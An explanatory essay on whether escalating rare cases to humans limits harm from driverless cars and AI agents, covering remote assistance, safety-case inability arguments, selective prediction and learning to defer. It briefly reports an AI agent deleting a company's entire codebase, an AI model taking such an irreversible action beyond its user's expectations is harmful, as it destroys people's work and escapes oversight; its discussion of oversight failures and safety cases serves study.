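# Does human escalation of rare cases limit the harm autonomous systems can do?

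## What is human escalation, and why might it limit harm?

Human escalation is an arrangement in which an automated system handles ordinary cases by itself and passes unusual ones to a person. For example, when an obstacle blocks a Waymo driverless taxi's usual path, the car stops and sends a question to a worker in a distant office. The worker suggests a way round, which the car then follows or rejects. Workers wait for these requests rather than watching the cars drive. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a worker spent on shift.

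Escalation means passing a case or a pending action to a person, who decides or advises before the system continues. The driverless vehicle industry calls this help remote assistance. Escalation goes further than abstention, which is a system's choice not to answer or act on a case. For example, a driverless car that parks itself and stays there has abstained, but it has escalated only if it also sends the case to a person.

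Software agents, AI programs that carry out a task through a series of actions on a computer, work in a similar way. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, sometimes pauses to ask its user what to do. Anthropic could study these pauses in detail because it can follow its own product's sessions from start to finish. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to Anthropic findings quoted by CFA UK, a British body for investment professionals.

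The reason for keeping a person on call is the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a lasting share of what a system encounters. These situations can be made up of ordinary things. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by the safety engineer Phil Koopman, gives the example of someone resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. If the pole is loose, the person is probably a construction worker, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent set of training data contains plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain that combination.

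More training data helps with the case that prompted it. But according to the online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, each rare problem differs in kind from the others, so fixing one doesn't fix the rest. Expanding to new places also reveals new problems. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that kept running into situations they weren't prepared for as the company expanded to 15 US cities.

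Escalation can fail because of the system or the person. A silent failure is a wrong action that the system takes without asking for help. Rubber-stamping happens when a person approves requests by habit, without a check that could lead to refusal. The obvious way to reduce silent failures is to send people more requests, but people who get too many stop reading them. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns developers about this problem and advises them to pause an agent only for high-risk actions, where a person's judgment can change the outcome.

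### Two claims about safety

People who find escalation reassuring tend to have one of two ideas in mind, and often both. The channel claim is that a designed channel to a human catches dangerous cases before they do harm. The incompetence claim is that an agent that fails at rare cases cannot carry out anything very damaging, whether or not anybody is watching. These claims are in tension because the channel works only if the system is fairly good at judging its own limits, while the incompetence claim depends on the system being bad at anything unfamiliar.

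Driverless vehicle companies make the channel claim with the most confidence. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote workers operate. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the senator that its cars send requests in ambiguous situations even when they could proceed with confidence, and that they resolve the vast majority of these before an agent replies. If this works as the companies describe, a request rarely delays the vehicle, an unanswered request leads to a safe maneuver, and the vehicle rejects unsafe advice, so a remote worker could hardly make matters worse.

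In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea to AI in general. They doubt that having a person approve every action will work, because they expect it either to become rubber-stamping or to lose out to cheaper, less safe products. They are just as doubtful about leaving safety decisions entirely to the AI. They see many options between the two, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes borrowed from older engineering fields, and systems that learn to escalate decisions based on how uncertain or risky they are.

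Koopman agrees that robotaxis need remote assistants, but he considers them essential to acceptable safety, while the companies describe them as a source of optional advice. The disagreement affects how much credit escalation deserves for limiting harm. If a vehicle stays safe when nobody answers, the fallback stop limits the harm, and the person mostly gets the vehicle moving again. If the vehicle needs the answer to stay safe, the person is part of the safety system, and their mistakes can cause harm. Figures on how often vehicles request help, and how often the reply changes what they do, would largely settle this. All seven companies declined to disclose how often their workers step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

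The incompetence claim starts from the premise that most plans for doing a great deal of harm have many steps, and that something unexpected is likely to happen at several of them. An agent that goes wrong whenever this happens will rarely complete such a plan. If, hypothetically, a plan had 50 awkward steps and the agent managed each one 90% of the time, with no second tries, it would complete the plan about once in 200 attempts.

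Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organizations do not hand consequential decisions to a system until it has done well at lesser ones, and that a system without common sense would fail along the way. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of something larger. Some developers train agents to maximize a single objective over a long period, a setup with a reputation for producing unintended behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in open-ended settings such agents "will be more ineffective than they will be dangerous".

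Safety researchers have developed a stricter version of the incompetence claim, called the inability argument. It is used in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) lay out the steps in *Safety Cases*. Testers first list the ways the system, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. They then design harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that cannot do them could not cause a catastrophe in any of those ways either. Developers train the system on these tasks to bring out any hidden ability. If it still fails by a wide margin, they have grounds to say that it could not cause the catastrophe even with every restriction removed.

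*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the same reasoning in its illustrative case, where the system is too weak to do serious harm even if it tries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes this reasoning among its standard arguments.

An inability argument does not fully support the incompetence claim, though. It covers only the particular tasks that the system has failed, and a general tendency to fail on unusual cases is not enough to establish it. Clymer and colleagues also expect the argument to stop holding as systems become more capable. They consider it strong for a system like GPT-2, an early language model, but rate its scalability "weak" because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

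*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for the incompetence claim. The researchers generally asked a model each question at least 30 times and split its errors into bias (the same mistake every time) and variance (a different mistake each time). The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In one model family, they were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. A system whose mistakes vary this much is poorly suited to pursuing a harmful goal over many steps. The models were from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and newer ones may behave differently.

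The same researchers expect AI systems to cause industrial accidents, which can happen without a plan. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this as an irreversible action beyond anything the user anticipated. Deleting files takes access but hardly any skill, so the incompetence claim applies at most to damage that is difficult to cause.

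### What has to go right

The channel claim has a longer list of requirements. For escalation to prevent a given error:

1. the system recognizes the case as one it may get wrong;
2. it asks before it acts;
3. it can wait safely for the answer;
4. its request reaches a person in time;
5. that person decides correctly.

Koopman lists four similar requirements for robotaxis, and he attributes every incident in the news to a failure of one of them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews human supervision in many fields and arrives at overlapping requirements. Whoever supervises a system must be able to detect its failures and understand what it is doing, and must have time to intervene.

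According to Koopman, recognizing unfamiliar cases is a huge technical challenge and far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly the cases its training did not cover. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Any remote worker knows what a closed lane is, but can help only if the car detects that it is uncertain before it drives in.

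A system can't ask a human before acting if the decision has to be made faster than a person can respond. Waymo says in its letter that remote assistance is not meant to help avoid collisions as they unfold; the car brakes and swerves by itself. Manheim and Homewood give fuel injection as another example of a process too fast for anyone to supervise as it happens. Software agents usually have more time, so their developers can require a pause before chosen actions. AWS recommends doing this, with enough context for the reviewer and a time limit on the decision. Someone still has to list the risky actions beforehand, and an action left off the list because it looks routine will go through without a pause, however unusual the circumstances.

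A driverless car that stops to wait for help can block the road. When such a car cannot continue, it falls back to a stopped or parked state called a minimal risk condition, usually at the side of the road. Markey's office points out that the car may struggle to get there without guidance. In early 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a local police officer, not a remote agent, got in and drove the car out of the way. Manheim and Homewood raise a related worry that having cars pull over and await instructions assumes someone is there to notice if anything has gone wrong, when a car delivering parcels may have nobody inside.

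Sending the signal takes up little of the time needed to get a person's help. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, and says the average wait for an answer is a matter of seconds. Koopman thinks a person could need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene, partly because the car may have already passed the important clue, such as a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The average wait also doesn't reflect surges in demand, such as when a power outage confuses many cars at once and the number of people on shift does not rise to match.

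For escalation to limit harm, the person must also give the right answer. A car that cannot make out the color of a traffic light cannot check the answer it gets, so a wrong one can send it through a red light. Companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice, but at least one Waymo did not, passing a stopped school bus in Austin after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. People may also rubber-stamp decisions. Manheim and Homewood describe workers whose job is to approve what a computer has already decided, which puts a "veneer of human oversight" on an automatic process. They want anyone who relies on a human in the loop to explain which risks that person addresses and how, because having a person there does not show that any risk is addressed.

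### Counting the errors that get through

A simple piece of accounting shows how the conditions combine. Let N be the number of decisions a system makes, p the share it would get wrong if left alone, and h the average harm from an error that nobody catches. Let r be the share of those would-be errors that the system escalates in time, and c the share of the escalated ones that the person corrects. The total harm is then

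H = N p h (1 − r c)

Without escalation, the system would make N p errors. If it escalates a share r of them to a person, who corrects a share c of those, N p (1 − r c) errors remain, each doing harm h on average. The share r depends on whether the system recognizes the case, asks before acting and reaches someone in time, while c depends on the person's judgment. Because r and c are multiplied, a low value of either limits how many errors escalation can remove. If r is 0.9, one error in ten remains even if the person corrects every error they are sent.

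The following invented numbers compare an early version of a system with a later one. The later version is ten times as accurate and makes ten times as many decisions, but it escalates its errors less reliably, and the people who receive them correct fewer of them.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions (N) | 1 million | 10 million |
| Share wrong if left alone (p) | 1% | 0.1% |
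| Errors if left alone (N p) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share escalated in time (r) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Share corrected once escalated (c) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Errors not escalated in time | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors escalated but not corrected | 900 | 4,000 |
| Errors that get through | 1,900 | 6,000 |
| Errors per decision | 0.19% | 0.06% |

The error rate per decision falls by more than two thirds, which a company could truthfully advertise, but the number of errors that reach the world more than triples. The whole increase comes from weaker escalation, because the growth in volume exactly cancels the gain in accuracy. If r and c were still 0.9, the later version would let through 1,900 errors, the same as before. Instead it lets through 6,000, two thirds of which went to a person who did not stop them.

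A system can make more errors in total and still reduce harm. If the later version took on nine million decisions from people who got more of them wrong, the change prevented harm on balance. The formula covers only what the system does, so a fair comparison also requires the record of whoever made those decisions before.

The formula also leaves out the harm done by waiting. It would miss the ambulance in Austin, because it counts a stopped car that has asked for help as a success. One way to include this harm is to add a term N e w, where e is the share of all decisions that the system escalates, including those it would have got right, and w is the average harm from a wait. Asking more readily raises both r and e, and past some point further questions cause more harm than they prevent. The formula also ignores cases where a person turns a right decision into a wrong one. Finally, the value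 of h can change. If the errors that a system fails to notice are worse than the ones it raises, better escalation of the mild ones will reduce the number of errors far more than it reduces the harm.

### Average harm and worst harm

Dividing H by N gives the average harm per decision, which can be low even when a single error does great harm. Suppose two more invented systems each make a million decisions. The first lets through 1,900 errors that cost $1,000 each, for a total of $1.9 million. The second lets through only 100 errors, of which 99 cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million, for a total of about $1.1 million. The second system does less harm in total and on average, but its worst error costs a thousand times as much as any error the first lets through.

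A good record is also weak evidence about the worst case, since the worst case may not have come up yet. Koopman compares it to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets. If each ticket has about a one in 292 million chance of winning the grand prize, the sample would almost certainly contain no grand prize, and anyone relying on it would conclude that no such prize existed. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for rare inputs that make an AI system misbehave catastrophically. Such inputs can be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. If each decision has a one in 10 million chance of ending in disaster, there is about a 90% chance that a trial of a million decisions will include no disasters. Over 10 million decisions, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

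Escalation can lower that one in 10 million, but it cannot limit the harm from an error that gets through, because r and c affect only how many errors get through. That harm is limited only by what the system is able to do. If the incompetence claim held, it would provide such a limit without any engineering. Engineers can also build one by running an agent in a sandbox that restricts what it can change, or by giving it access only to what its task requires. A coding agent with no permission to delete the codebase cannot delete it, even if it does not ask a human first.

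## Can a model tell which cases it will get wrong?

Escalation can prevent an error only if the system recognizes that it may be about to make one. Machine learning researchers study this ability through selective prediction, in which a model may abstain. They can measure it by having a model answer every case in a labeled set, then checking whether the cases it would have declined are the ones it got wrong.

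### Deciding when to abstain

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The predictor f takes an input x and produces an answer. The selector g takes the same input and outputs 1 if the system should answer, or 0 if it should abstain. Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold, and the most common score is the highest probability the model assigns to any answer. Two numbers describe how the pair performs:

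Coverage: φ = E[g(x)]

Selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / φ

Here y is the right answer, E is the average over all cases, and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest version is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For example, if a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 16 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. If confidence had nothing to do with being right, the curve would be flat, because the remaining answers would be no better than the ones removed. If the model ranked every right answer above every wrong one, each abstention would remove an error until none were left, so a model that is right 80% of the time could reach zero risk at 80% coverage.

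Where to set the threshold depends on what errors and abstentions cost. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, gives the best choice when those costs are known. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and an abstention costs c. If the model's top answer has probability q of being right, answering costs 1 − q on average. Abstaining is cheaper when c is less than 1 − q, so the system should abstain whenever

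q < 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. The system should answer at a q of either 0.88 or 0.96, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them.

The rule assigns the same loss to every error. If a particular error has a loss of L instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1 − c/L. With c at 0.2, an error a thousand times worse than usual raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9998, and few models produce probabilities accurate enough to use such a threshold. The value of c also depends on how well the person who receives the case would handle it.

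Chow's rule also requires the true probability for each case. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says this can't be known exactly in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that it is especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method doesn't use error costs. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method looks for the threshold that meets it with the most coverage.

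A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone isn't enough for good abstention. A model that is right on 80% of cases and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which cases to pass to a human. Abstention depends on ranking, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces the gap between real selectors and an ideal one to five sources of error, and shows why calibration by itself cannot repair the errors in ranking.

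### How well models judge themselves

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv showed that even a simple confidence score could work well on familiar data. They used about 25,000 labeled ImageNet photos to choose a confidence threshold below which ResNet-50, an existing image classifier, would not answer. After allowing for the chance that this sample was unusually easy, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the error rate was no more than 2% when the model answered 59% of photos. This was top-5 error, which counts the model as right if any of its five best guesses is correct. When only the first guess counted, the model could answer just 26% of photos under the same 2% limit.

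Newer models that handle both images and language show a similar tradeoff. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and had it report its confidence in each answer. When the model answered almost every question, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. Withholding answers below a confidence threshold lowered that to 9.4%, with 63.7% of questions still answered. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 23 to 6, but 35 more answers were withheld, about half of which would have been right.

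A language model can also judge whether it will succeed before it tries. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) told six models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. To measure what each model could solve, they sampled five of its answers to every problem. They counted a math problem as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science problem as solvable if at least three were. They scored the choices by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing solvable and unsolvable problems. Choosing correctly every time scores 1, and choosing by coin toss scores about 0.5 or a little less.

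Without training, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.74 on math, and four of the six were close to chance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices raised the scores to between 0.75 and 0.89. Science scores were lower after the same training, between 0.57 and 0.69. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, which may judge themselves more accurately. Within the study, though, the largest Qwen3 model scored lower than the smallest in both subjects after training.

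A model can attempt about the right share of problems and still be poor at choosing which ones to attempt. After a different kind of training, a Qwen3 model chose to attempt 82.4% of the math problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a problem were correct. It would have been right more often, 81.8% of the time, by attempting every problem. A company that checks only whether its system asks for help about as often as it should would miss these errors.

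Agreement among several of a model's answers to the same problem predicts its errors nearly as well as a trained judgment does. On math with one of the Qwen3 models, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, and the trained judgment scored 0.80. But the model has to work through the problem five times before deciding whether to pass it on.

### What a guarantee covers

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold that keeps the average loss below a limit, whatever model it is applied to. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with n labeled cases that played no part in training, known as calibration cases. They then choose the least cautious threshold for which

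(total loss on the n cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit and B is the largest loss a single case can cause. Adding B amounts to assuming that the next case will go as badly as possible. With 999 calibration cases, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 1%, the calibration losses can add up to at most 9.

The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. This holds even for a poor model, which will abstain more. The calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The loss must also have a maximum, and it must never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious.

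Selective risk, the error rate among the cases a model answers, doesn't meet that last condition, because a higher threshold can remove right answers and leave wrong ones. The original method can still limit wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the model declines. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to selective risk by adding a correction for how much the result depends on any single calibration case. In an ImageNet test with 1,000 calibration photos, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points. Without it, accuracy was just below the 90% target.

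The guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). A company that calibrates once could draw an unlucky sample and exceed the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 99.9% guarantee is stricter in this respect because it limits the chance of this happening.

Neither kind of guarantee controls which kinds of cases the errors occur in. Suppose a system accepts 10,000 cases under a 1% error limit, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 are of one rare kind, such as a person resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the model gets every ordinary case right and every rare case wrong, its error rate is exactly 1%. The system has met the limit, even though it escalated none of the rare cases to a human.

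The 100 errors may also be the most harmful ones. Developers can account for this by measuring loss in dollars instead of counting errors, but then B becomes very large. If the worst error costs $1 million and the limit is an average of $10 per case, n + 1 must be at least 100,000, so developers would need at least 99,999 labeled cases before the model could answer any cases under this method, even if it made no errors during calibration. If the loss has no upper bound, the guarantee doesn't apply.

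### Groups that gain less from abstention

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that errors do concentrate in this way. They chose five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. One is for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

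The researchers grouped the cases in each dataset by the right answer and whether the cue was present, then gradually raised the confidence the model needed to give an answer. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy gained much less. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, having the model answer only the half of cases it was most confident about raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, which tests identifying hair color in celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

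Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can reduce its accuracy on a group of cases that it gets wrong more often than right. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 such cases right and 60 wrong. If it misreads the same cue each time, many of its wrong answers will be confident. Keeping only the 40 most confident answers might leave 10 right and 30 wrong, which lowers accuracy from 40% to 25%. Jones and colleagues proved that when a group's confidence follows a symmetric distribution of a common type, such as the bell curve, abstention steadily raises accuracy on that group if the model was right at least half the time before abstaining, and steadily lowers it otherwise.

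They also tested training the model to minimize its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst groups as well. This training method requires someone to label the groups in the training data, so it can only help groups that developers already know about.

Another option is to guarantee an error limit for each group of cases separately. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. With a single threshold for deciding which questions to answer, errors exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed. The alternative was to set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, using a stricter statistical test because several groups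 were checked at once. On the original mix, the language model Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 11% of trials with a single threshold and in none of 500 with separate ones, but the share of questions it answered fell from 85% to 48%. On a harder test, the two stronger models either abstained on every question or still exceeded the limit in some group.

Rare groups are the hardest to certify because each one needs its own calibration cases. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a group is at most 10%, a developer needs about 30 examples with no errors. Showing that it is at most 1% takes about 300. A developer may have seen the rarest situations once or never, and may not have thought of them as groups.

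### Unfamiliar cases

The guarantees above also assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that under distribution shift, their limit loosens as the two sets differ more. If developers know exactly how the mix of cases has changed, they can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration cases most like the new ones. Otherwise, they have to rely on the model becoming less confident on unfamiliar cases.

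In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang tested how well a model's own probabilities identify the questions it will get wrong. They trained a language model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then gave it an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset. When the system used the model's probabilities to decide which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of them while keeping 80% of its answers correct. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 75%. At 90% accuracy, the system could answer 21%, compared with a possible 67%. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so it didn't abstain on enough of them.

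The researchers then trained a second, simpler model to predict when the first would be wrong. Its only inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's top five probabilities. Training it on a mix of SQuAD and a third dataset, which wasn't used in the test, raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 48% to 56%. Training on one kind of unfamiliar question therefore helped somewhat with another kind, but closed less than a third of the gap to a perfect ranking.

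Ortiz tested a different kind of shift by giving Gemini 6 frames from each video instead of up to 18 and asking the same questions. The model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that its confidence doesn't reflect a lack of evidence. More encouragingly, with the same threshold, the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Confidence must therefore have dropped on enough questions to keep the error rate steady, even though the median didn't change.

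A model's estimates of its own uncertainty become less reliable as conditions move further from its training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method predicted a number, such as the strength of a concrete sample, and gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On familiar data, the conformal methods' ranges contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. The researchers then tested conditions outside the training data, including concrete older than any in the training set and a new type of engine fault. For the 11 methods that always gave a range, the average rate fell to between 40% and 75%. Tuning the methods on familiar data gave almost no indication of which would do better in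 the new conditions.

### Why an unfamiliar input can get high confidence

A standard classifier has to divide 100% of its probability among the answers it knows, even if none of them fits. It does this by giving each answer a score and converting the scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, the probability of the favorite depends only on the gap between their scores:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

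A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this gap almost always becomes large far from the training data in a common type of neural network. These networks divide the possible inputs into regions and apply a simple linear formula in each one. Moving away from the training data in a fixed direction eventually leads into a region that never ends. There, the gap usually grows in proportion to the distance, so confidence approaches 100% even though no training example supports it.

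This argument has limits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that pixel brightness is limited, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. Developers can also counteract the effect. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on inputs unlike the training data, with little effect on accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a "none of these" answer and proves that this stops confidence in the real answers from growing without limit.

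These fixes work best on inputs that look nothing like the training data, but many rare cases partly resemble it. The hand on the stop sign is a new combination of familiar things, and the X-ray without a chest tube looks like many healthy ones. The model can be confident in such cases because the input resembles its training data, so these fixes may not help.

Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs that look unlike the training data, have the same weakness. They can also flag too many inputs. Kamath and colleagues point out that models often answer unfamiliar questions correctly, so abstaining on all of them would withhold many correct answers.

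Developers can instead train several versions of a model, called an ensemble, and treat a case as doubtful when the versions give different answers. Rabanser found a way to do this with less computation, using copies of a single model saved at different points in its training. In the engineering tests, ensembles ranked their errors correctly under shift but underestimated how large the errors were. A developer could use such a ranking to send the most doubtful 5% of cases to a person, but a fixed threshold chosen on familiar data would let too many bad predictions through. Versions trained on the same data may also learn the same misleading cue and agree on the wrong answer.

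A separate model can check the first model's output. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, score image captions with a second model that compares each caption with those of similar images in a reference collection. This identified which captions to reject better than other methods did, without relying on the first model's confidence. However, the collection must contain similar images, which is least likely for a rare case.

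One of the 12 methods that Lawal and colleagues tested could abstain when its calibration data had too little in common with the new case. Under the strongest shifts it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets that went beyond the training range. On the concrete data, only 67% of the few ranges it gave contained the true value. Abstaining this often is reasonable when the calibration data are so little use, but a system that escalated every such case would send people nearly all of its work at once.

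## Does handing hard cases to a person improve results?

When a system abstains and refers a case to a person, the referral achieves nothing if that person makes the same mistake the system would have made. Learning to defer therefore trains a model together with a rule that sends each case to the model or to a human expert, whichever is more likely to get it right. It replaces the constant penalty c that Chow's rule applies to every abstention with an estimate of how often the expert would get that kind of case wrong.

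### Comparing the model with the expert

David Madras and colleagues introduced the modern version of the idea in 2018. They showed that a system that accounts for an expert's strengths and biases can be more accurate and fairer than one that only knows when to abstain. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag worked out how to train such a system reliably. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, restate the standard setup. A classifier h gives an answer h(x) for each case x. A rejector r outputs 0 to keep the case or 1 to send it to the expert, whose answer is m. If y is the right answer, the joint loss is

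L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) 1{m ≠ y}]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Only one of the two terms counts for any case: the model's error if the system keeps it, or the expert's error if the system defers. The loss is lowest when the system defers whenever

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x)

The left side is the chance that the expert is right about a case like x, and the right side is the chance that the most likely answer, k, is right. The system should therefore keep a case when the model's confidence is 60% and the expert would be right 55% of the time, but defer to the expert when those figures are 95% and 98%. The expert can do better than even a perfect model because they may know something that x leaves out, such as a patient's history. If the expert's time costs something, the system should defer only when the expert's advantage is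 larger than that cost.

Developers can't train a neural network directly on this loss because networks learn through small adjustments, which usually leave the number of errors unchanged. They use a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's version adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and gives it its own score. Each training example pushes up the score of the right answer and, if the expert got that example right, the score for deferring. In use, the system defers when "defer" has the highest score.

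This surrogate is consistent, which means that minimizing it also minimizes the joint loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for a closely related loss. If the surrogate is within u of its minimum, the system's average loss is within 2√(Cu) of the lowest possible, where C is the largest loss a single decision can cause. With C at 1, guaranteeing a gap of no more than 0.02 means getting within 0.0001 of the surrogate's minimum, which takes a flexible model and plenty of data.

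Consistency doesn't prevent every problem during training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that choose among several experts. One recent method rewards only the highest-scoring expert who got each example right, and lowers the scores of any others who were also right. One expert's small early lead can then grow until the system hardly ever consults another who specializes in a rare kind of case. Scoring each expert separately avoided this in simulations.

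### When the expert struggles with the same cases

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans of three kinds, with these invented figures:

| Kind of scan | Scans | Model right | Expert right | Model's errors | Expert's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 99% | 98% | 7 | 14 |
| Blurred | 200 | 60% | 62% | 80 | 76 |
| Unusual anatomy | 100 | 85% | 97% | 15 | 3 |

The model alone makes 102 errors. If it is well calibrated, its 200 least confident cases are the blurred scans, but sending those to the expert prevents only 4 errors. Sending the 100 scans with unusual anatomy instead prevents 12. If the expert's time were no concern, the best policy would be to send both kinds, leaving 86 errors. If each referral had to prevent at least a twentieth of an error on average to justify the expert's time, the blurred scans would not be worth sending.

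The model's own record can't show how many errors are prevented by sending the blurred scans to the expert. If the expert could read 95% of them correctly, sending them would prevent 70 errors instead of 4, but the model's confidence scores and risk-coverage curve would not change.

Breast cancer screening provides some evidence that AI systems and radiologists have overlapping weaknesses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial AI system on scans from Norway's screening program. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The figure stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after radiologists judged the scan normal.

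But many interval cancers may be impossible to see on the earlier scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the scans from 119 such cases and found nothing abnormal in 82. Sending those scans to another radiologist would probably not have helped.

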